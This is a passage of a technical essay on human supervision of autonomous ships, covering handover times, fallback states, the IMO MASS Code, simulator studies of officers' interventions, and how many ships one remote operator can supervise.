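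Researchers also obtained the two figures in different ways. In an experiment, a clock records when the alert sounds and when the participant acts. The masters had to remember emergencies that may have happened years earlier, when they were too busy to check the time. People tend to round such times to whole minutes, and a master may be reluctant to admit having been slow. Nobody checked whether masters who felt ready had understood the situation correctly. The sample was small, and only 37 respondents answered every question.

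The survey is good evidence that a master who is called needs minutes, but weak evidence that the number is three. It is weakest for the slowest masters, for whom the designer most needs reliable figures. A researcher could measure the time directly by calling officers from their cabins without warning and recording how long they take to correctly answer questions about the traffic. In simulator experiments, participants usually expect something to happen, so their times are probably shorter than they would be on a quiet night at sea.

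### The periodically unattended bridge

If ships began to leave the bridge empty for part of a voyage, masters and officers would routinely depend on software to call them when needed. On a periodically unattended bridge, the software keeps the watch in defined conditions, such as open sea with good visibility and little traffic. An officer remains on duty but may rest or do other work until the software calls.

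Many ships already run their engine rooms this way, with the duty engineer sleeping in a cabin and getting up if an alarm sounds. Wróbel and colleagues also make this comparison, but it has limits. A standby pump can often replace a failed one while the engineer is on the way, whereas an oncoming tanker keeps approaching while a person prepares to take control.

In June 2026 Avikus, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipping company Polaris and the classification society ABS began a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge" for low-risk use in the open ocean, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Polaris evaluates unmanned bridge for open ocean navigation*. ABS (2026) reports that the partners will review the concept's safety, design and operation, and publish the results along with the gaps in the technology. The partners, as companies that hope to sell the equipment,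 expect the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach commercial use. Japan's autonomous ships are already in commercial service, so this claim applies only to ships whose bridge may be empty.

The idea has a respectable safety argument behind it. People are poor at monitoring a system that rarely requires them to act, and Britain's accident investigators noted in their annual report of July 2025 that under-stimulated watchkeepers find other things to do. Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, quotes Kalevi Tervo of the equipment maker ABB, who sees an "automation sweet spot" in calm conditions on the open sea, where the software works well, little is happening and the crew could use the rest. A rested officer who arrives in three minutes may be more useful than an exhausted one who has been on the bridge all night.

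But the ship then needs minutes of warning instead of seconds. In the head-on example, an operator at the controls needs the warning when the other ship is at least 2.3 miles away, and a master who has to be called needs it at 3.5 miles or more. Radar normally shows a large tanker well beyond either distance. A small wooden boat may appear much later, although a slow boat also leaves more time. If the boat lies still, a warning at 2 miles gives the container ship ten minutes before a collision, which is just enough for the master. Higher speed makes the problem worse, and Wróbel and colleagues calculate that a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles in the five minutes a master takes to respond.

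Leaving the bridge empty also removes safeguards that no specification lists. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant, points out in Laursen's article that a human lookout who knows the passage plan may step in when the officer is distracted. The software would have to detect by itself that conditions were no longer suitable for an empty bridge, in time for the officer to get there.

### Bringing the operator up to date faster

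Porathe has proposed two ways to shorten the understanding stage ashore. The first is a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", a single screen that opens when an alert sounds. Porathe explains in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021) that the display should summarise the situation at a glance, show how the software interprets the situation and what it plans to do, and let the operator change the plan with a simple action.

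In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) sketches an example of an alert screen. A coloured border shows how serious the alert is. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge, and a short text gives the software's analysis under the collision regulations. The screen also shows the weather and visibility, alternative manoeuvres the operator can select, and a timer counting down to when the system will carry out its own plan.

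For the container ship, the display might read "Tanker ahead, head-on, will turn 40 degrees to starboard in 6 minutes". An operator who agrees doesn't need to do anything, but one who knows there are fishing nets to starboard could slow down instead.

If the operator doesn't answer before the timer runs out, the ship turns as the software planned, whereas without the timer nobody would turn it. The operator's delay is therefore harmless as long as the plan is sound. Porathe insists that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared person. He compares such a handover to Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic and the flight system abruptly returned control to the pilots. The aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people aboard.

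Porathe says that whether an operator should get "six seconds or six minutes" depends on how complex the situation is and how closely the operator has been following it. He suggests assigning operators a readiness level for each part of a shift. The ship could then adjust its behaviour to how quickly its operator could respond. For instance, it might warn at 3 miles if the operator were watching closely, and at 5 if the operator were occupied elsewhere.

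The second proposal deals with short interruptions of the link. The control centre runs a copy of the ship's navigation software on the same data. When the link fails, the copy carries on from the last data received and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. The copy may still receive AIS positions of nearby vessels from coastal stations. When the link returns, the operator has less to catch up on.

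The prediction goes out of date quickly. If the tanker turns just after the link fails and the shore receives no AIS signal from it, the ship will react to the turn but the copy will not. The operator could then be following an encounter that no longer exists, so the screen would have to mark predicted positions clearly.

Neither idea has much evidence yet. Porathe based the 2021 proposals on desk research because the pandemic prevented interviews with users, and the 2023 paper is also conceptual. He acknowledges that the display has a more basic difficulty, because the software can summarise a problem correctly only if it has interpreted it correctly. Handovers are most necessary when it has not. A wrong summary that shows no uncertainty could delay the operator more than a plain radar picture would, so the designer should keep that picture easy to access.

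### Fallback states, and why stopping can be dangerous

A better display shortens the stages of taking control, and a fallback state gives the person more time by keeping the ship safe for longer. Under paragraph 8.4 of the MASS Code, designers should define in advance how the ship enters and recovers from each fallback state, and should be able to test this. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need several independent fallback states available at any time, and none should create an intolerable risk.

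A single failure does not always trigger a fallback state. If one radar fails but the ship can still navigate safely with the other, the IMO calls this a degraded state, and the voyage can continue. If the ship has left its envelope and cannot reach a fallback state, it is in an unsafe state and its operators turn to contingency plans.

The MUNIN project chose stopping as the fallback for ships that lost contact with the shore. Porathe, who worked on MUNIN, later argued that stopping is not always the best choice. A ship in mid-ocean with no other ship within 30 miles might as well continue on its course. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it would do better to check for traffic and leave the lane before stopping, while warning others by radio and signals.

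Even if the container ship slows to 6 knots at the 6-mile warning, the deadline is only about 25 seconds later. The time to the collision rises from 14 to 18 minutes, ignoring the time it takes to lose speed, but a slower ship takes longer to move out of the tanker's path, so it has to start its turn earlier relative to the collision. If the container ship stops completely, it stays in the tanker's path and can no longer steer clear.

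A state can also be safe for one machine but dangerous for the ship. The automatic shutdown on the *Viking Sky* protected the engines but left the ship drifting towards rocks. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown, since sheltered water was only about half an hour away. He wrote before the investigators published their final report, and engines running short of oil might have failed anyway. Deferring the shutdown would have been risky, but the crew could at least have weighed the risk to the engines against the risk to the ship, which the shutdown system could not do.

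### Choosing a cautious manoeuvre with a vision-language model

If the right fallback depends on the situation, the system has to interpret the situation. Conventional collision-avoidance software works mainly with positions and speeds, so it may steer around a buoy without recognising that its flag means divers are in the water. The experimental system in *Foundation models on the bridge* uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and answers in text, to choose a cautious manoeuvre while the operator assesses the situation.

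When an alert comes, the system takes one image from the forward camera. Other software identifies the water in the image and draws up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths that keep clear of everything else. The model picks a path, or zero to hold position, and gives a brief reason. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot until the alert ends or the operator takes control. If the model returns no valid answer, the boat holds position.

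The researchers tested the choices on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. For each scene, at least 11 people marked which paths were acceptable and which was best.

| Method | Choice acceptable | Choice among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Best-performing model, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% |
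| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than either fixed rule, but how much better is uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. In about a third of the scenes, it chose a path outside the acceptable set, even though the software had already removed paths that ran too close to obstacles.

In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the boat's movement for one minute. The model's choices took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Staying on course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The distances are small partly because the boat was moving at only one knot.

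The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best descriptions scored 0.87 but took 30 to 60 seconds. Some models reached 0.83 in six or seven seconds, which is probably the better trade-off when an operator is waiting. The models had the most trouble with diver's flags. Almost two-thirds of the answers about them fell into the lowest quarter of all scores, compared with about 1 per cent of the answers about fires. Some of the poor answers still included sensible advice, such as slowing down and keeping clear, which an operator in a hurry might take as a sign that the system had detected the divers.

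The team also ran the whole sequence on the water, during the same five sessions when experts at the Prometheus workstation took over a ferry. The researchers triggered the alert by hand, the model chose a path after about 30 seconds, and the expert steered the ferry to the dock. The runs show that the parts work together, but they did not test whether the system would raise the alert by itself at the right time.

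Thirty seconds is tolerable for a ferry that starts from rest in a sheltered harbour. In the head-on encounter, the two ships would come 400 metres closer in that time. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones are likely to be faster and more accurate. A faster model would still be limited to a forward camera and a single choice among straight paths. A large ship would need radar, a view astern and the ability to revise that choice as other vessels moved.

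### "Ample time" in the MASS Code

Under paragraph 8.7.4 of the MASS Code, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness and assume control. The IMO does not specify how long that is. As with delay on the link, no single figure would suit every ship. But a shipowner could now call three minutes ample because the average master claims to need no more, even though some masters in the survey needed five or ten.

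A flag state could instead require a time budget for every foreseeable handover, giving the time allowed for each stage and the evidence behind it. The times for the human stages should come from tests with the people who will do the job, under conditions such as being called from a cabin at night. They should be long enough for nearly all of those people, because roughly half would need longer than the average.

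Paragraph 14.2.1.15 applies when command of a ship passes to a remote operations centre, within a centre or between two centres. The new master needs enough time, resources and procedures to establish situation awareness and become "fully familiar" with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility. This suits a planned change of command, but nobody could become fully familiar with a ship in the few minutes before a collision. The owner therefore needs to make sure that whoever receives emergency handovers already knows the ship.

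Paragraph 18.2.5 covers the transfer of control. The necessary information should pass between the ship and the control stations, and it should be possible to control the ship from only one place at a time. Both ends should clearly show where the ship is being controlled from. The ship must remain under control throughout the transfer, even if something at the remote centre has failed.

Paragraph 16.5 adds that the override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls and able to give control immediately. An immediate override shortens only the sixth stage, so an operator can press the button within a second of the alert without knowing where the tanker is.

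Even "immediately" leaves some room for interpretation. On the ferry in *Foundation models on the bridge*, the operator's joystick takes effect at once but initially at half strength, while the software's commands fade out over a set period. This smooths the transition, and if the signal drops midway, the ferry returns to automatic control. But in an emergency, an operator who pushes the joystick hard to one side expects a full response. A flag state would have to decide whether half strength counts as control.

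## Whether supervisors intervene when they should

An override that works immediately helps only if the supervisor uses it at the right moments. A supervisor can fail by letting a bad manoeuvre go ahead or by interrupting a good one. Interrupting a good manoeuvre can be risky, even if it seems cautious, because the operator has to find another in less time, while nearby ships may already be reacting to the first.

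### Watching without steering

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to do the parts that are too difficult to automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask a person to check a machine that they installed because it does the job better. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice the person gets at taking over when it fails.

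A supervisor's attention suffers first. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research, which found that even motivated people watching a display for rare signals began to miss more of them after about half an hour. A watch at sea typically lasts four hours. An officer who is steering has constant reason to look up, to check the effect of each change of course. A supervisor sees the same water, but on most watches nothing would go wrong if they stopped looking.

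Conventional ships have this problem too. In March 2025 the cargo ship *Solong* collided with the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored 13 miles off the English coast. *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (Bensalhia, 2025) reports that neither ship had a dedicated lookout, although conditions were patchy. Britain's accident investigators later said that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to a developing problem, and called for a radical rethink of the role of human watchkeepers.

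Skill fades more slowly, through lack of practice. In Lynch's breakdown of a remote operator's work, only 13 per cent of the operations belonged to a survey that went to plan, so the operator would rarely practise the rest. Officers expect the same on larger ships. *1,009 Ship Officers Explain Why They Do Not Trust Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes a Norwegian University of Science and Technology survey of more than a thousand officers, whose main worries included skill erosion, emergencies and the loss of human judgement. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) quotes one respondent's prediction that crews would be "much less engaged and know less", for example about navigation.

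Respondents also wanted a person to be able to override the system. These two views are hard to combine, because an override is less useful if the person using it has forgotten how to navigate. But the survey records what officers expect of a technology that may threaten their jobs, and does not measure any loss of skill. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same officers before and after a year or two of supervising, and could start with the crews of Japan's autonomous ships.

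Today's supervisors learned to navigate on conventional ships, but their successors may not. Experiments with working officers could therefore show better supervision than future supervisors will provide, at least where it depends on skill.

### Eight encounters in a Norwegian fjord

In 2024 Norwegian researchers reported what is probably the most direct test of whether officers intervene when they should. Seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through eight encounters in a full bridge simulator, for a total of 56 runs. The simulation was set in Storfjorden, a fjord three to four nautical miles wide where ferries cross every half hour. The researchers chose difficult encounters from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings, including several in which the ships had departed from the collision regulations.

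Each run began with the officer away from the bridge. When the ship approached a difficult situation, the officer received a notification and went to the bridge. A chart showed the original route and, as a dotted red line, the evasive manoeuvre the system proposed. The officer then had one to two minutes to judge the manoeuvre before the ship carried it out. In some runs the system proposed keeping course and speed, for instance because its own ship was the stand-on vessel.

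The researchers had drawn the proposals by hand and made some of them dangerous or clumsy. The experiment therefore did not test any real navigation software, but every officer saw the same traffic and the same proposals. Experiments on ordinary steering cannot keep conditions identical in this way, because each participant's first turn changes the situation they face next.

Three experts, who could replay the traffic, independently judged whether each encounter called for an intervention. The method excludes any encounter on which they disagree. In one of the eight encounters, the container ship had to give way to a northbound ferry on its starboard side, while another vessel to port had to give way to the container ship. The system correctly proposed passing behind the ferry, so the officer should have left it alone.

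### Scoring a supervisor

The researchers used three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of necessary interventions that the officer made in time.
- Specificity is the share of sound proposals that the officer left alone.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right.

The published totals imply that four of the eight encounters needed an intervention. Across the 56 runs, the officers made as many correct interventions as correct decisions to do nothing, and missed interventions were as common as unnecessary ones. An intervention must therefore have been needed in half the runs, or 28. Each encounter was run seven times, so those 28 runs cover four encounters.

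One officer intervened in seven of the eight encounters, including every one that required intervention. Another intervened only twice. The table shows the first officer's scores, the best scores the second could have achieved and, for comparison, the scores of a hypothetical officer who always intervenes.

| Officer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervened seven times | 4/4 = 1.0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
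| Intervened twice, if both times were necessary | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1.0 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Always intervenes | 4/4 = 1.0 | 0/4 = 0 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

The second officer could thus score higher on accuracy than the first, even though the second would have let two dangerous manoeuvres go ahead. The researchers suggest that sensitivity is perhaps the most important measure, but an officer can get a perfect score on it by taking control every time. Anyone who certifies supervisors needs to see both sensitivity and specificity.

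Excluding any interventions that came too late to count, the group intervened as many times as it should have (28), but some of those interventions were in the wrong encounters.

The officers' accuracy in judging whether to intervene varied widely between encounters. In one, all seven intervened correctly, so the accuracy was 1.0. In another, five of the seven overrode a sound proposal, so the accuracy was 0.29. In that encounter, a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship although the regulations made the ferry the stand-on vessel. Officers who expected the ferry to hold its course may have found the system's plan hard to explain.

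Two of those five needless interventions brought the container ship dangerously close to another vessel, and the ship would have been safer if the officers had not intervened. The officers did not know this when the researchers interviewed them, and believed they had understood the situation and acted well.

The interviews also showed that several officers who intervened needlessly did not object to the proposal. They wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible rather than wait for the system to start it, and the fastest intervention came after 15 seconds. Turning early is often good seamanship, so these cases look more like a fault in the controls than in the officers' judgement. A button that approves the manoeuvre and starts it at once would probably have prevented some of them.

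Officers also rated how well they understood the system's reasoning, but these ratings had no clear connection with how often they intervened or how accurate they were. With only seven participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, but the result is a reason for caution about approving a system based on whether its users say they understood it. The study can't show whether better explanations would help, because the officers received hardly any beyond the line on the chart.

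The individual scores are rough estimates. An officer who scored 4/4 could have a true sensitivity as low as 47 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The officers were used to simulators but new to this system, and might have done better after a month with it. The researchers also kept only encounters on which the experts agreed. This excluded cases in which good navigators would reach different conclusions, which a supervisor at sea also has to decide.

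### When almost every proposal is good

Half the encounters in Storfjorden needed an intervention. No authority would knowingly approve a navigation system that was wrong half the time. A real supervisor would therefore see far fewer bad proposals, and the same scores would mean something different.

Suppose that one proposal in 100 is bad, and that the operator's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are bad, and the operator stops 70 of them and misses 30. The operator also interrupts 30 per cent of the 9,900 sound proposals, which makes 2,970 needless interventions, or about 42 for every necessary one.

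The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

| Share of proposals that are bad | Necessary interventions | Bad proposals missed | Needless interventions | Needless for each necessary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 700 | 300 | 2,700 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 30 | 2,970 | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 3 | 2,997 | 428 |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. As the system improves, the operator has fewer errors to correct but just as many opportunities to make things worse by intervening.

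Supervision can also make a good system more dangerous. In the third row, assume that each bad proposal would have led to one dangerous situation. The operator prevents 70 of these. If more than one needless intervention in 42 creates an equally dangerous situation, supervision causes more harm than it prevents. The two close encounters in Storfjorden show that this can happen, but both came from the encounter that officers found hardest to judge, so they are weak evidence of the usual rate.

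Real operators would probably interrupt far fewer than 30 per cent of sound proposals, because most encounters at sea are simpler than these, and the officers in Storfjorden generally did well when the traffic was simple. If specificity rose to 0.99, there would be 99 needless interventions and 70 necessary ones, which seems tolerable. But sensitivity may also fall. In experiments on baggage screening, people miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare, because they get used to finding nothing. A supervisor who has seen 500 sound proposals in a row may well check the next one less closely.

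### Eager and reluctant supervisors

An operator can make fewer needless interventions either by getting better at recognising bad proposals or by becoming more reluctant to intervene. A count of interventions does not show which of these has happened.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, distinguishes between how well operators can tell good proposals from bad and how readily they intervene. The operator judges how dangerous a proposal looks and intervenes if that impression passes a threshold. Bad proposals look more dangerous on average, but the impressions of good and bad proposals overlap, so any threshold will lead to some wrong decisions. In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for good proposals and one for bad. For an operator with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.7, the centres of the curves are about one standard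 deviation apart.

If this operator raises the threshold until specificity reaches 0.95, sensitivity drops to 0.28. Out of 10,000 proposals with 100 bad ones, needless interventions fall from 2,970 to 495, but the operator misses 72 of the bad proposals instead of 30. A manager who looked only at the number of interventions would see the drop but not the additional misses.

This has become a practical concern in Norway, where the public roads administration requires the ferry on the Lavik–Oppedal route to run with minimal human intervention. In *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, Aarset (2026) reports that two researchers, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, ask whether penalties for taking control could influence critical safety decisions. Judging by the model, they could, unless the penalty also made operators better at recognising bad proposals,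 and it is hard to see how it would. A ferry company that wants fewer interventions could instead have experts review each one afterwards, as in the Storfjorden experiment, and treat the needless ones as faults to investigate in the display or the software.

Trust also affects how readily supervisors intervene. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) had 26 people with varying experience at sea watch an autonomous ship avoid a vessel approaching from starboard. Their trust grew gradually while the ship followed its route, fell sharply when it chose and carried out a manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. They trusted the ship more when its manoeuvres followed the collision regulations and came at a suitable time than when they came much too early or at the last moment.

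The participants only watched, so nobody knows whether the drop would have led them to intervene. But it came just when a supervisor has to decide whether to do so. A designer could make that decision somewhat easier by having the ship turn when a competent officer would. This might also make the supervisor less watchful, and a manoeuvre that looks familiar can still be wrong. In the crossing encounter, a well-timed turn behind the ferry would look normal to an operator who, like the software, had missed the fishing boat beyond it.

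In simulator trials of route exchange, in which ships share their intended tracks, participants generally trusted the shared routes and most used them to make decisions, but ships broke the collision regulations more often when the function was available. These breaches may not have been dangerous, since officers who know each other's plans may agree on a safe solution that departs from the regulations. Still, the mariners who worried in early interviews about relying on a broadcast route may have been right.

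In *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 105 studies and reports and found a noticeable gap in research on trust, especially on how it relates to safety and efficiency.

Work on road vehicles suggests a way to reduce needless interventions without making operators more reluctant to intervene. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, remote operators monitored automated vehicles through an interface that showed how likely each one was to need help. A timer ran whenever a vehicle stood still, and a visual alert appeared after ten seconds. Operators made fewer unnecessary interventions with the alert than without it, possibly because it showed them that the system had detected the stop. On a ship, a short message saying that it is holding its course because it is the stand-on vessel might have a similar effect.

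### Gamers and navigators

In the Storfjorden experiment, the system always called the officer. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) also tested a case in which the system did not call the supervisor. In their experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 32 people supervised simulated autonomous ferries from shore. Each participant dealt with a handover first and then a takeover.

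The researchers varied five things, each with two settings.

| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or video gamers | Both had useful skills; neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Performance was worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Performance was worse with 20 seconds |
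| Decision support system | Present or absent | Performance was worse without it |

The effect of time fits the analysis by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, in which available time mattered most. That analysis also had 32 participants and shares several authors with this study, so it probably uses data from the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation.

The finding on monitoring time is the most surprising, given earlier research on vigilance. But Veitch and colleagues compared 5 minutes with 30, and in classic experiments attention started to decline at about 30 minutes. Participants in a laboratory experiment also know that something is likely to happen soon, unlike an operator in the third hour of an uneventful night watch. The result is reassuring about short watches but is little help in deciding how long a centre's shifts can safely be.

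A 2023 preprint by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng on the same experiment reports that monitoring time did affect performance when combined with time pressure. This would make sense if a bored operator could recover within a minute but not within 20 seconds. Background also mattered in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, with gamers having the advantage. The published paper gives both results less weight. Such combined effects are harder to establish than simple ones because they rely on comparisons between smaller groups.

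Even the simple comparisons are imprecise. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, with one participant in each. The design is efficient because every participant contributes to all five comparisons, but each comparison is still between two groups of about 16 people. With groups of that size, an experiment is likely to detect only large differences, of around one standard deviation, where the average member of one group outperforms 84 per cent of the other. The experiment could have missed a smaller but still important difference between navigators and gamers.

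It would therefore be premature to staff a remote operations centre with gamers. The participants dealt with brief critical events on ferries, and Veitch's published dataset covers their performance and reaction times. Reaction time is a fair test when 20 seconds remain, but it is less useful in an encounter like the one with the cruise ship in Storfjorden, where the officer had to work out why a ferry was not following the regulations. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), studies of remote operators' training rank navigational competence as highly important.

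Another limitation is that the handover always came before the takeover. By the time of the takeover, participants had already practised and knew that the automation could run into trouble. Supervisors at sea don't get this practice before a takeover, so the experiment may make takeovers look easier than they are.

### Looking without seeing

To take over, a supervisor must notice something that nobody has pointed out. Researchers tested this by adding a passenger in a gorilla suit to a simulated ferry scenario, adapting a well-known psychology experiment. Half of the 32 participants did not report the gorilla, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 16 had looked straight at it.

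Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. People concentrating on one task can fail to notice something unexpected in full view. Navigators were no less likely than gamers to miss the gorilla, and participants who had monitored for 5 minutes were no less likely to miss it than those who had monitored for 30. Participants watching three vessels missed it more often than those watching one.

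An operator who ignores a gorilla on the passenger deck to watch the traffic may have the right priorities, because the gorilla does not affect navigation. But the operator might also miss a passenger climbing over the rail, who would be in the same part of the picture and might be equally unexpected. The result also limits what a centre can learn by monitoring its operators, because an eye-tracker can show where an operator is looking but, like the bridge watch alarm, cannot show whether the operator has noticed anything.

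Engineers who monitor machinery from shore face related problems, including change blindness (missing a change on a display) and attentional tunnelling (giving all of one's attention to a single problem). *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) describes a simulator study in which 16 marine engineers monitored an engine room remotely with two systems designed to support situation awareness. The paper argues that people are wrong to think only navigators need situation awareness. The eighteen low-oil alarms on the *Viking Sky* support this point, since the engineers saw and accepted every one.

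### Testing supervision at the pace of the sea

Man and Persson describe most existing research on remote ship operation as conceptual or based on simulation. Field trials so far do not show whether supervisors intervene when they should. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, for example, the five experts who took over a real ferry already knew that an anomaly had occurred.

Researchers have a practical reason to include many bad proposals in their experiments, which would otherwise take too long. Suppose that a supervisor sees five proposals in a four-hour watch and that one in 100 is bad. A bad proposal would then appear once every 20 watches on average. To observe 30 of them, researchers would need 600 watches, or 2,400 hours in a simulator, and would still know the sensitivity only to within about 16 percentage points. In Storfjorden, researchers collected 28 such cases in 56 short runs.

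Researchers can get more from each run by measuring when people intervene as well as whether they do. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used a recording of a simulated tracked robot exploring a map, with failures built in, so every participant saw the same run until they intervened. The researchers could examine whether experts intervened closer to the failure than novices did, and simulate the outcome of each intervention. Participants could intervene only once per mission, which makes them easier to compare but gives them a reason to hold back that a ship's supervisor would not have.

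Experts' time is another bottleneck. *A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) compares remote operators' decisions in a training simulator with those of an AI collision-avoidance system. Software can score thousands of runs this way, but the comparison is a poor measure of supervision because an operator who rightly overrules the software will look like one who made a mistake. Those cases matter most, and judging them requires a standard that doesn't come from the system being supervised.

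The 2025 review of decision support recommends requiring evidence of operators' competence, not just completion of a course. Simulator tests would include degraded sensors, delayed communications and emergency handovers. This is a sensible response to the loss of practice, provided that operators repeat the tests, because a pass in the first month is weak evidence of competence after two years of hardly touching the controls.

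A remote operations centre could also borrow a method from airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards. On a quiet watch, the centre could occasionally display a staged bad proposal that the ship would never carry out, and record whether the operator objected. Over several years, this would produce the sensitivity figures that experiments cannot provide, from experienced operators on full-length watches. It would also give them something to look for. However, an operator might mistake a real bad proposal for a test, or send a real command in response to a staged one. The software would have to block such commands and end the exercise as soon as another vessel came near.

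## How many ships one operator can supervise

The officers in the Storfjorden experiment each supervised one ship. A remote operations centre that worked the same way would save little on watchkeepers, because it would only move them ashore. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. Seven ships with an operator each would need about 30 people, whereas having one operator on duty for all seven would need four or five.

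Krogness reports that Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF wants ships to become independent enough for one crew to oversee several. This would cut costs and ease a shortage of officers, which a 2021 industry forecast put at about 89,000 by 2026. The savings from smaller crews may not be enough to pay for the technology, though. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) cites a cost comparison in which an autonomous ship became economical only because its designers could build it for cargo without accommodating people.

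### The fan-out formula

In robotics, the number of machines one person can operate is called fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from two times. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

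If each ship can run by itself for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one operator can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 ships. While one ship runs, the operator can give the six others five minutes each.

The MUNIN project proposed a similar number, six ships per operator. The operator would look closely at each ship for five minutes and then passively monitor all six for 30 minutes. But Arholm points out that MUNIN's report does not explain how the project chose or tested this pattern, and calls the results inconclusive.

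Doubling the neglect time to 60 minutes or halving the interaction time to two and a half would each raise the fan-out from 7 to 13 if the other time stayed the same. But the two times affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich note that a more capable machine can take longer to instruct, and that people need more time with each machine as the number grows, because they have more to remember. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. If a ship in a busy strait needs five minutes of help after every ten minutes alone, three such ships take up all the operator's time. An operator who can manage seven ships in mid-ocean may therefore be overloaded when three of them approach port.

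The number of ships an operator can supervise also depends on how much the operator trusts them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. If each ship can manage alone for 30 minutes, an operator who distrusts the ships and checks each one every ten minutes has time for only three. An operator who trusts each ship for an hour can supervise more, but leaves them without the help they need for the second half of that hour.

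Supervising seven ships would also take all of the operator's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five ships would take 71 per cent of the operator's time, so a cautious centre would assign each operator no more than four.

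Their main objection to the original formula is that it leaves out waiting. A ship may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each ship waits an average of five minutes, the result drops from seven ships to 30/10 + 1 = 4.

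Cummings and Mitchell tested their model with a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator only had to deal with exceptions, the reduction was 36 per cent. Applied to the seven ships, these reductions would leave between two and four. Drones on a bombing mission make different demands from cargo ships, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

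### When two ships need help at once

The basic formula works only if the ships need help one at a time. Suppose instead that each of the seven needs help one-seventh of the time, at moments unrelated to the others. While the operator is helping one ship, each of the other six has a 6/7 chance of not needing help, so the chance that none of the six needs help is (6/7)^6, or about 40 per cent. That leaves about a 60 per cent chance that at least one other ship needs help at the same time.

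This calculation is still optimistic, because other ships can start to need help while one is waiting for it. A standard queueing model accounts for this. In the table, neglect times vary randomly around an average of 30 minutes and interaction times around an average of five, and the operator helps one ship at a time.

| Ships per operator | Chance that another ship needs help, ignoring queues | Average wait for help |
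|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.7 minutes |
| 3 | 27% | 1.6 minutes |
| 4 | 37% | 2.7 minutes |
| 5 | 46% | 4.1 minutes |
| 7 | 60% | 7.9 minutes |

In the head-on encounter with the tanker, an operator at the controls who was warned at 4 miles had 3.8 minutes to spare. If the operator were supervising five ships, the average wait for their attention would use up all of that time. Many waits would be shorter. The operator could also leave a minor engine fault to deal with the tanker, but only after recognising that the tanker was more urgent.

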